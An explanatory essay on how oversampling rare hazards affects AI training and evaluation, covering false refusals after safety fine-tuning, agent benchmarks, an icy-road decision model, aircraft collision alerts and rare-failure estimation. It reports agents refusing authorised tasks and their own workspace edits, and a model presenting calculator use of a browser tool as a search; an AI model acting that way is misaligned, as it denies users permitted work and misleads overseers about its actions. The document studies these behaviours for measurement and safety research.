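Adding safe prompts that resemble harmful ones to the training mix doesn't always work. Lu and colleagues found that a training step on a harmful prompt strongly affected the model's response to safe look-alikes, and that this link stayed strong throughout ordinary fine-tuning. To weaken it, they added a contrastive stage before safety fine-tuning, which pushes the model's internal representations of the two kinds of prompt apart. This stage used the 250 safe prompts from XSTest and 500 harmful ones, and the standard mix followed unchanged. They compared this with adding the same 250 safe prompts to the standard mix.

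XSTest was no longer a fair test after this training, but Lu and colleagues used four other benchmarks (CoCoNot, OR-Bench, OKTest and PHTest), each with between 300 and 3,269 safe prompts. The table shows the average share of prompts refused across these four.

| Model | Standard mix | Look-alikes added | Contrastive stage first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 22.5% | 22.5% | 11.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.0% | 22.5% | 12.0% |
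| Llama-3-8B | 18.3% | 18.3% | 8.5% |

Just adding the look-alikes to the fine-tuning mix helped only one model. They made up about 1% of the mix and weren't derived from the harmful requests in it, which may be why they helped less than the matched examples that Xue and colleagues used. The contrastive stage roughly halved refusals in all three models. Safety on harmful prompts fell by one or two points in the larger models and rose by nine in the smallest. Llama also lost two to six points on tests of general knowledge and reasoning. The share of harmful requests in the fine-tuning mix didn't change, so the improvement must come from the models learning to tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

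*Safety for Whom?* (2026) supports using close pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair concern the same event or institution, but one is a request for a factual explanation and the other is a request to persuade people. Adding such pairs sharply reduced false refusals near the boundary, while refusals of the target harmful prompts stayed high.

False-refusal rates varied widely across the benchmarks included in the averages. After training on the standard mix, Qwen2.5-7B refused 13% of the prompts in OKTest and 66% of those in OR-Bench. A single false-refusal rate therefore means little unless the benchmark is named.

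### Agents that use tools

An agent with access to files, accounts or websites can often find out while working whether an action is allowed. A hazard hidden in the original request may then become observed. In *AgentBoundary*, Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents make use of this, with sets of tasks that share the same tools and workflow but differ in whether the task looks risky and whether the agent has permission. The table gives some of their results.

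| Model | Risky-looking but authorised tasks completed | Safe on routine-looking but unauthorised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B Uncensored | 90.2% | 66.4% |

These figures come from researchers who didn't develop the models, and an incomplete task isn't necessarily a refusal. SmolLM3-3B, a small model, completed only 4.6% of the authorised tasks, but it also did badly at nearly everything else. The uncensored version of Qwen completed 90.2%, which suggests that most of the original's failures came from caution rather than lack of skill.

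Some refusals occur because an agent misreads its situation. *1GC-7RC* (2026), a benchmark of research tasks, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes mistook its own workspace files for untrusted code and refused to edit them. The designers added a note to every agent's instructions explaining that the files belonged to the agent.

If agents differed only in how common they took harm to be, those that completed more authorised tasks would also allow more unauthorised actions. But Kimi K3 completed twice as many authorised tasks as GPT-5.5 with the same safety score. Yang and colleagues also trained a separate model to revise an agent's reasoning just before it acts, using what the agent had learned so far. Across ten systems, this raised completion of authorised tasks by an average of 18.2 points and safety on unauthorised ones by 5.4 points. Correcting an agent's estimate of how often requests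 are harmful would normally improve one of these and worsen the other. However, Yang and colleagues didn't examine the agents' original training data, so they can't tell how much of the caution came from an excess of harmful examples.

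## Which error is safer, and when

On the icy road, leaving training uncorrected risks needless caution, while correcting to the wrong frequency risks crashes. If ice occurs on 1 drive in 1,000, the uncorrected driver goes slowly and earns 0.99 less per drive than it would by going fast. If the designer corrects to 1 in 1,000 but the true frequency is 5 in 1,000, the driver goes fast and earns 4.95 per drive instead of the 8 it would earn by going slowly. That loss of 3.05 is about three times as large.

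Choosing the wrong speed loses 1,010 times the difference between the true frequency of icy roads and the break-even frequency of 0.00198. The loss grows at the same rate on either side of break-even, but the frequency can't fall below zero. Driving too slowly therefore loses at most 2 per drive, while driving too fast would lose 1,008 per drive if every road were icy.

Other payoffs can reverse the comparison. In every row of the table, the uncorrected driver trains at q = 0.1 and drives slowly. The corrected driver trains as if the frequency of ice were 0.001.

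| Payoff of a crash | Payoff of a slow drive | Break-even frequency | Loss without correction, if p = 0.001 | Loss with correction to 0.001, if p = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 8 | 1 in 505 | 0.99 | 3.05 |
| −500 | 8 | 1 in 255 | 1.49 | 0.55 |
| −100 | 8 | 1 in 55 | 1.89 | 0 |
| −10,000 | 8 | 1 in 5,005 | 0 | 0 |
| −1,000 | 5 | 1 in 202 | 3.99 | 0.05 |
| −1,000 | 9.5 | 1 in 2,020 | 0 | 0 |

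Leaving the oversampling uncorrected becomes the worse error if the penalty for a crash is halved or the payoff of a slow drive is lowered to 5. If a crash is ten times as bad, or a slow drive earns 9.5, both drivers go slowly and the correction makes no difference.

### Uncertainty about the true frequency

Designers rarely know p exactly, but for a single drive, this uncertainty is not a reason to skip the correction. Going fast is worth 10 − 1,010p, which is linear in p, so its average over several possible values of p depends only on their mean.

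Suppose the designer thinks p is probably 0.001 but sees a 20% chance that it is 0.005. The mean is then 0.0018, going fast is worth 8.18, and fast is still the better choice. At a 30% chance, the mean is 0.0022, going fast is worth 7.78, and slow is better. The better choice changes from fast to slow at about 24.5%. A designer who is certain that p is 0.0018 should choose the same speed as one who sees an 80% chance of 0.001 and a 20% chance of 0.005.

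Uncertainty can still justify caution by raising the mean. The true probability of a rare event is often several times higher or lower than the estimate, and the chance that it is higher raises the mean more than an equal chance that it is lower by the same factor reduces it. If the designer's median estimate is 0.001, with a 95% chance of being within a factor of ten of the true value, a lognormal distribution gives a mean of 0.00199. This is about twice the median and just above break-even, so the driver should go slowly. But uncorrected training at q = 0.1 makes the driver act as if the probability were 0.1, about 50 times that mean.

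Over many drives, the mean alone is no longer enough to choose a speed, because all the drives share the same unknown p and the designer can learn about it. In the 20% case, knowing p before choosing a speed would be worth 0.61 a drive (0.2 × 3.05). A driver that always goes slowly might never learn p if ice is noticeable only at high speed.

If a crash ends the service, uncertainty about the frequency of ice can also make going fast look better. At a known frequency of 0.0018, a fast driver has a 16.5% chance of completing 1,000 drives without meeting ice. If there is instead an 80% chance that the frequency is 0.001 and a 20% chance that it is 0.005, the mean is the same, but the chance of completing all 1,000 drives rises to 29.5%. In this case, uncertainty counts against leaving training uncorrected.

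### Correcting to a pessimistic frequency

A designer who fears underestimating p can correct to a higher figure. To train as if the frequency of ice were 0.0022, with q still at 0.1, the designer gives icy drives a weight of 0.022 and dry ones a weight of about 1.109. Going fast then scores 7.78, so the driver goes slowly. The driver still gets plenty of practice on ice, and anyone who thinks the figure is too pessimistic can see it and dispute it.

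Without a sensor, the pessimistic driver behaves the same as the uncorrected one. The two differ once they have the imperfect sensor from the first section, which detects 90% of icy roads and gives a false alarm on 5% of dry ones. A driver corrected to any frequency between 0.011% and 1.85% learns to slow down on an alarm and otherwise go fast. A designer whose best estimate is 0.1% could therefore correct to 1.8% without changing the driver's behavior.

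The uncorrected driver ignores the sensor and always goes slowly. This loses 1.80 a drive if p is 0.001 and 1.39 if p is 0.005, the frequency at which caution seemed the safer error. With a sensor available, leaving the oversampling uncorrected is the wrong choice at both frequencies, because a driver who responds to warnings gets most of the protection while giving up much less.

Nor does leaving training uncorrected guarantee pessimism. In the race-car experiment, the uncorrected curriculum gave the car too little ice.

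### When no probability is credible

Averaging over p assumes that the designer can say how likely each value is. For a robot entering an environment that nobody has studied, a figure such as "a 30% chance that p is 0.005" may be little more than a guess.

Robust decision theory deals with choices of this kind. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability of drawing black is consistent with both preferences. *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) gives axioms that permit such preferences. A person whose preferences satisfy these axioms acts as if they ranked each option by its lowest expected utility across a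 set of possible probabilities.

If the designer knows only that p lies between 0.001 and 0.005, going fast is worth 4.95 in the worst case and going slowly is worth 8. The maxmin rule therefore favours going slowly, regardless of how likely 0.005 is.

Minimax regret, which Savage proposed in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951), instead picks the option whose largest possible loss, relative to the best choice, is smallest. Going slowly could lose 0.99 and going fast 3.05, so this rule also favours going slowly. But the two rules can give different answers. If p lies between 0 and 0.003, going fast is worth 6.97 at worst, so maxmin still favours going slowly. Minimax regret favours going fast, because going slowly could lose 2 and going fast only 1.03.

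For this choice between two speeds, each rule is equivalent to correcting to a particular frequency: the top of the range for maxmin and the midpoint for minimax regret. The robust argument is therefore a good argument for correcting to a pessimistic frequency. It supports uncorrected training at q = 0.1 only if 0.1 is a plausible frequency of ice. Similarly, the equivalence with CVaR supports uncorrected training only if the designer really cares about the worst 1% of drives.

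A serious weakness of maxmin is that the choice depends entirely on where the range ends. If the designer can't rule out a frequency of 0.002, the driver must go slowly, however much evidence points to 0.0001. Records can narrow the range without fixing p exactly. If 10 of 10,000 recorded drives were icy, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. All of these values are below break-even, so under all three ways of choosing, the driver would go fast.

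### When caution causes harm

The loss from needless caution stays below 2 only because a slow drive always earns 8. If a slow car instead had a 1 in 500 chance of a rear-end collision with a payoff of −1,000, a slow drive would earn 5.98 on average, and the break-even frequency of ice would roughly double to 0.4%. With p at 0.001, the uncorrected driver would then lose 3.01 per drive, almost as much as the driver that wrongly went fast.

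Caution in a safety system can also lead people to ignore it or turn it off. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which is mandatory on large airliners worldwide, warns pilots about nearby aircraft. If the threat grows, it can issue a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson write in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* that TCAS has substantially reduced the risk of mid-air collisions. But Kuchar and Drumm (2007) warn in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* that false alarms may lead pilots to distrust it and ignore its alerts. On approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, TCAS alerts so often that many pilots turn resolution advisories off.

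The system also withholds these advisories near the ground, below 1,100 feet when an aircraft is climbing and below 900 feet when it is descending. NTSB (2026), a presentation by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes these limits as a tradeoff to minimise nuisance alerts.

*100% Preventable* (Ishara, 2026) reports that 67 people died when an airliner approaching Reagan Washington National Airport collided with an Army helicopter on January 29, 2025. The airliner's crew received a traffic warning about 20 seconds before the collision. TCAS, working as designed, issued no resolution advisory because the airliner was already below the limit for issuing one. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* states that an advisory could have given the crew real-time instructions to avoid the collision.

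The missing advisory was one of several problems. The helicopter was flying above its published route altitude, and a blocked radio transmission kept its crew from hearing part of an instruction. The accident therefore shows a drawback of designing a system to avoid nuisance alerts, but doesn't prove that an advisory would have prevented the collision. The NTSB has since objected that proposed legislation would only require regulators to evaluate whether lower limits are feasible in ACAS Xa, a newer system for airliners.

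TCAS is not a learned policy, so oversampling didn't cause its false alarms. But a learned system that gave too many warnings could provoke the same response. For example, the icy-road driver might only advise a human. With p at 0.005, advice to slow down on every drive would earn 8 if the human followed it, but 4.95 if the human learned to ignore it, which is no better than having no system. Advice based on the sensor would earn 9.39 if the human followed it.

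The designers of ACAS X, the family of systems that includes ACAS Xa, explicitly penalise unnecessary alerts. Holland and her co-authors explain that ACAS X was optimised against a cost function, first to increase safety and reduce alerts, and later to suit operational needs. According to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*, investigators concluded that the newer systems could have significantly reduced the risk of the Washington collision.

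ACAS X has also been run through millions of simulated near misses, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Can AI replace air traffic controllers* (2025). Near misses are much rarer in ordinary flying, so the share of those simulations that ended in an alert can't be used to estimate how often pilots would get a needless alert.

### Why measurement needs the correction

An agent can learn the right policy from the wrong hazard frequencies, because training only has to rank the available actions correctly. But the decision to deploy the agent depends on how often it will fail, and the wrong frequencies give a wrong estimate of that. The driver that always goes fast, for example, crashes on 10% of drives in a simulator with q = 0.1 but on 0.1% of real drives.

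An uncorrected test can also rank policies incorrectly. Suppose policy A crashes on 1% of icy drives and 0.01% of dry ones, while policy B crashes on 5% of icy drives and 0.001% of dry ones. If a tenth of test drives are icy, A crashes on 0.11% of them all and B on 0.50%, so A looks more than four times as safe. In real driving, where only 0.1% of drives are icy, A crashes on 0.011% of drives and B on 0.006%, so B is safer.

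Uesato and colleagues give an example in which the decision depends on the size of the failure rate. A company judges that one accident caused by its self-driving car would outweigh the benefits of 100 million faultless miles. If the car crashes more than once in 100 million miles, the company is better off not deploying it. Plain testing would need about 300 million miles without a crash to show with 95% confidence that the rate is lower.

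Oversampling could shorten the test, but only with a correction. If a car's true crash rate were one per billion miles, and all its crashes happened in a few kinds of dangerous situation, a test that made those situations 1,000 times as common would record about one crash per million miles. Without weights to correct for the oversampling, the company would reject the car even though it is ten times as safe as required.

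### Testing agents for rare failures

Uesato and his co-authors estimate the failure rate with the network they trained to predict failures, which scores each starting condition x with an estimated probability of failure, f(x). In their driving task, x is the shape of the track, and in the humanoid task it is the starting pose. Their estimator works as follows:

1. It draws a starting condition from the ordinary distribution and keeps it with probability √f(x). Otherwise it draws again.
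2. The agent runs from the condition it kept.
3. A failure counts as 1/√f(x), and a success counts as zero.
4. The estimator averages these results and multiplies by the average of √f(x) over ordinary starting conditions.

Steps 3 and 4 together apply the likelihood ratio. The tester must be able to sample ordinary starting conditions but doesn't need to know how probable each one is. This removes one difficulty with Carey's procedure for choosing an expert, which required knowing the probability of each input.

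The estimator uses the square root of the failure rate to account for chance events after the start. If one pose always leads to a fall and another does so 1% of the time, the estimator keeps the first for testing 10 times as often as the second, rather than 100 times. The second pose's outcome is less predictable, so it needs more tests than you would expect from its failure rate alone.

The researchers measured how many episodes each method needed to have a 95% chance of estimating the true rate within a factor of three. On the driving task, the corrected estimator needed 750 episodes and plain sampling needed 11,000. On the humanoid task, they needed 15,000 and 510,000. These 14-fold and 34-fold reductions are much smaller than those from searching for a single failure, because the estimator has to cover every important way of failing, while a search can stop at the first failure it finds.

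They also compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different points in training. In plain testing, 36 never failed, so the tester could only choose among those at random. Choosing with the corrected estimator instead gave a policy that was more than three times as reliable.

If the network gives a dangerous pose too low a score, the estimator will rarely test it, and a small test will often make the agent look safer than it is. Clipping the large weights would turn this tendency into a lasting bias. Uesato and colleagues argue that their network usually overestimates the danger instead, because it learned from weaker agents that failed more often. As a safeguard, a tester can run plain sampling alongside the estimator and use the plain result if it finds several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial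 Sets* (2026) notes that even when an estimator is correct on average, it is hard to know how much to trust an estimate from a small number of simulations, and proposes an estimator with guarantees for limited samples.

Choosing only the starting conditions doesn't help with hazards that develop later. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, use an adversary that controls the environment at every step, and weight each step by its likelihood ratio. Unlike RARL's adversary, which concentrates on the worst failure, theirs is designed to produce failures in proportion to their true probabilities.

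In a small grid world where the agent failed about 4 times in 1,000, the method's estimate settled after an average of 552 episodes, compared with 19,306 for plain sampling. Its episodes were about four times as long, so it needed roughly a ninth as many simulated steps. The two methods produced nearly the same estimate, and the weighted estimates varied less between runs.

### Measuring rare behaviour in language models

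Newer research applies the same correction to language models, which generate text partly at random and may give a harmful answer only once in thousands of attempts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Qwen2.5-7B went from the same 1.6% to 64%, so testing one answer per request would not have revealed the difference between the two models.

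To reduce the number of samples needed, Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely. They weight each answer by its likelihood ratio, so a harmful answer that the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to give as the original model counts as a thousandth of a failure. They report that 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000. The same number of samples from the original model would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answers.

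Each estimate applies to one request. The researchers found that even innocent changes of wording could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude, so the risk in deployment also depends on how often people use each wording.

Estimates for events far rarer than this are hard to check. Yang and colleagues therefore choose events whose probability they can calculate separately, such as whether a particular word or fragment appears anywhere in a response. At each position, the model's predictions give the probability that the word or fragment will first appear there. Adding these probabilities gives a useful estimate from every response, even if the word or fragment never appears.

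The researchers used this check to test estimates made from 128 weighted samples from GPT-2, a small and old model. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, the estimates were within about 1.2 orders of magnitude in 95% of repeated runs, on average, which means an error of up to about 16 times in either direction. A designer couldn't use such an estimate to choose between two similar risks, but could use it to tell a one-in-a-billion event from a one-in-a-million one.

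Testing at the true frequencies makes weights unnecessary. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this with ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI draws past conversations at random, removes the last answer and has an unreleased model write a new one. The paper compares the resulting forecasts with forecasts from "challenging prompts", real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave.

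The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 92% of cases where a behaviour's frequency later changed by at least half, compared with 54% for challenging prompts. To forecast actual rates, the researchers converted the challenging-prompt results using the relationship they had found in earlier releases, a crude form of correction. The simulation still did better in 6 of 9 categories, but overall it did no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

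Some forecasts were far off even though the conversations came from real use. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. The real rate was 21 times as high, at 35.2 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, which can include how answers are generated and how tools behave. Likelihood ratios for the prompts couldn't correct such errors.

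According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the method also can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and adversarial testing is still necessary for those. An adversarial test can show that a rarer failure is possible, but estimating how often it will happen requires correcting for oversampling. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates the probability that prompts will make a model consume excessive resources. Its estimates vary substantially with the reference distribution of prompts, so a tester who gets that distribution wrong can still get the wrong failure rate after the correction.

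### Conditions that favour each choice

Correction is easiest to defend when good records exist and the hazard is hidden. The records only have to show which side of the break-even point p falls on, which can take little data when p is far from that point. If p could lie on either side, the designer can correct to the mean or to a pessimistic figure.

If the agent can always tell whether a hazard is present before it must act, and can learn separate behaviour for each case, a designer can leave the oversampling uncorrected and focus on giving the agent enough practice.

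Leaving training uncorrected is also a better choice when the agent has a safe fallback that causes little disruption, especially if nobody can estimate p. A warehouse robot may lose very little by stopping for a few seconds whenever it is unsure, but an aircraft or a car in fast traffic can't stop without creating new dangers. The designer should check how often the agent would use the fallback at realistic frequencies, since even short pauses add up if they happen on every trip.

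Irreversible loss is a reason for caution, but the designer can often include it in the reward. If a crash on ice would also prevent 1,000 later drives worth 8 each, its payoff becomes −9,000 and the break-even frequency falls to 1 in 4,505. A driver corrected to 0.001 then goes slowly because its reward includes the full loss. The designer also can't count on learning from early mistakes, so it makes sense to begin with the highest plausible frequency and lower it as records accumulate, provided that the records come from a source such as weather stations and don't require the driver to take the risk. If no finite penalty seems large enough, the frequency stops mattering and uncorrected screening is appropriate.

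Correction matters much more when anyone will use the agent's risk estimates for another purpose. After a sensor alarm, the uncorrected driver estimates a 67% chance of ice, but the true chance is 1.8%. The driver slows down either way, so the error does no harm on that drive. But a road authority that sent a gritting truck whenever the estimate passed 50% would send one after every alarm, and about 98% of those trips would be unnecessary.

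*Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that risk predictors trained on resampled or reweighted data often produce many false alarms. This kind of reweighting gives rare failures extra influence, whereas weighting by a likelihood ratio reduces oversampled failures to their true share. The paper studies data with more than 10,000 safe examples for each dangerous one. At that ratio, if a predictor caught 99% of dangerous states and raised a false alarm on 1% of safe ones, about 99% of its alarms would be false.

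Their own method filters out obviously safe states, then trains a classifier on the rest. Its last stage uses only episodes that end in failure, and the published formula for that stage includes no likelihood ratio. They evaluate the result with curves that show how well it separates dangerous states from safe ones. A predictor can do well on that test even if all its probabilities are ten times too high. Its ranking would still help a tester choose which scenes to run next, but a planner that used those probabilities to decide whether the risk justified braking would brake too often.
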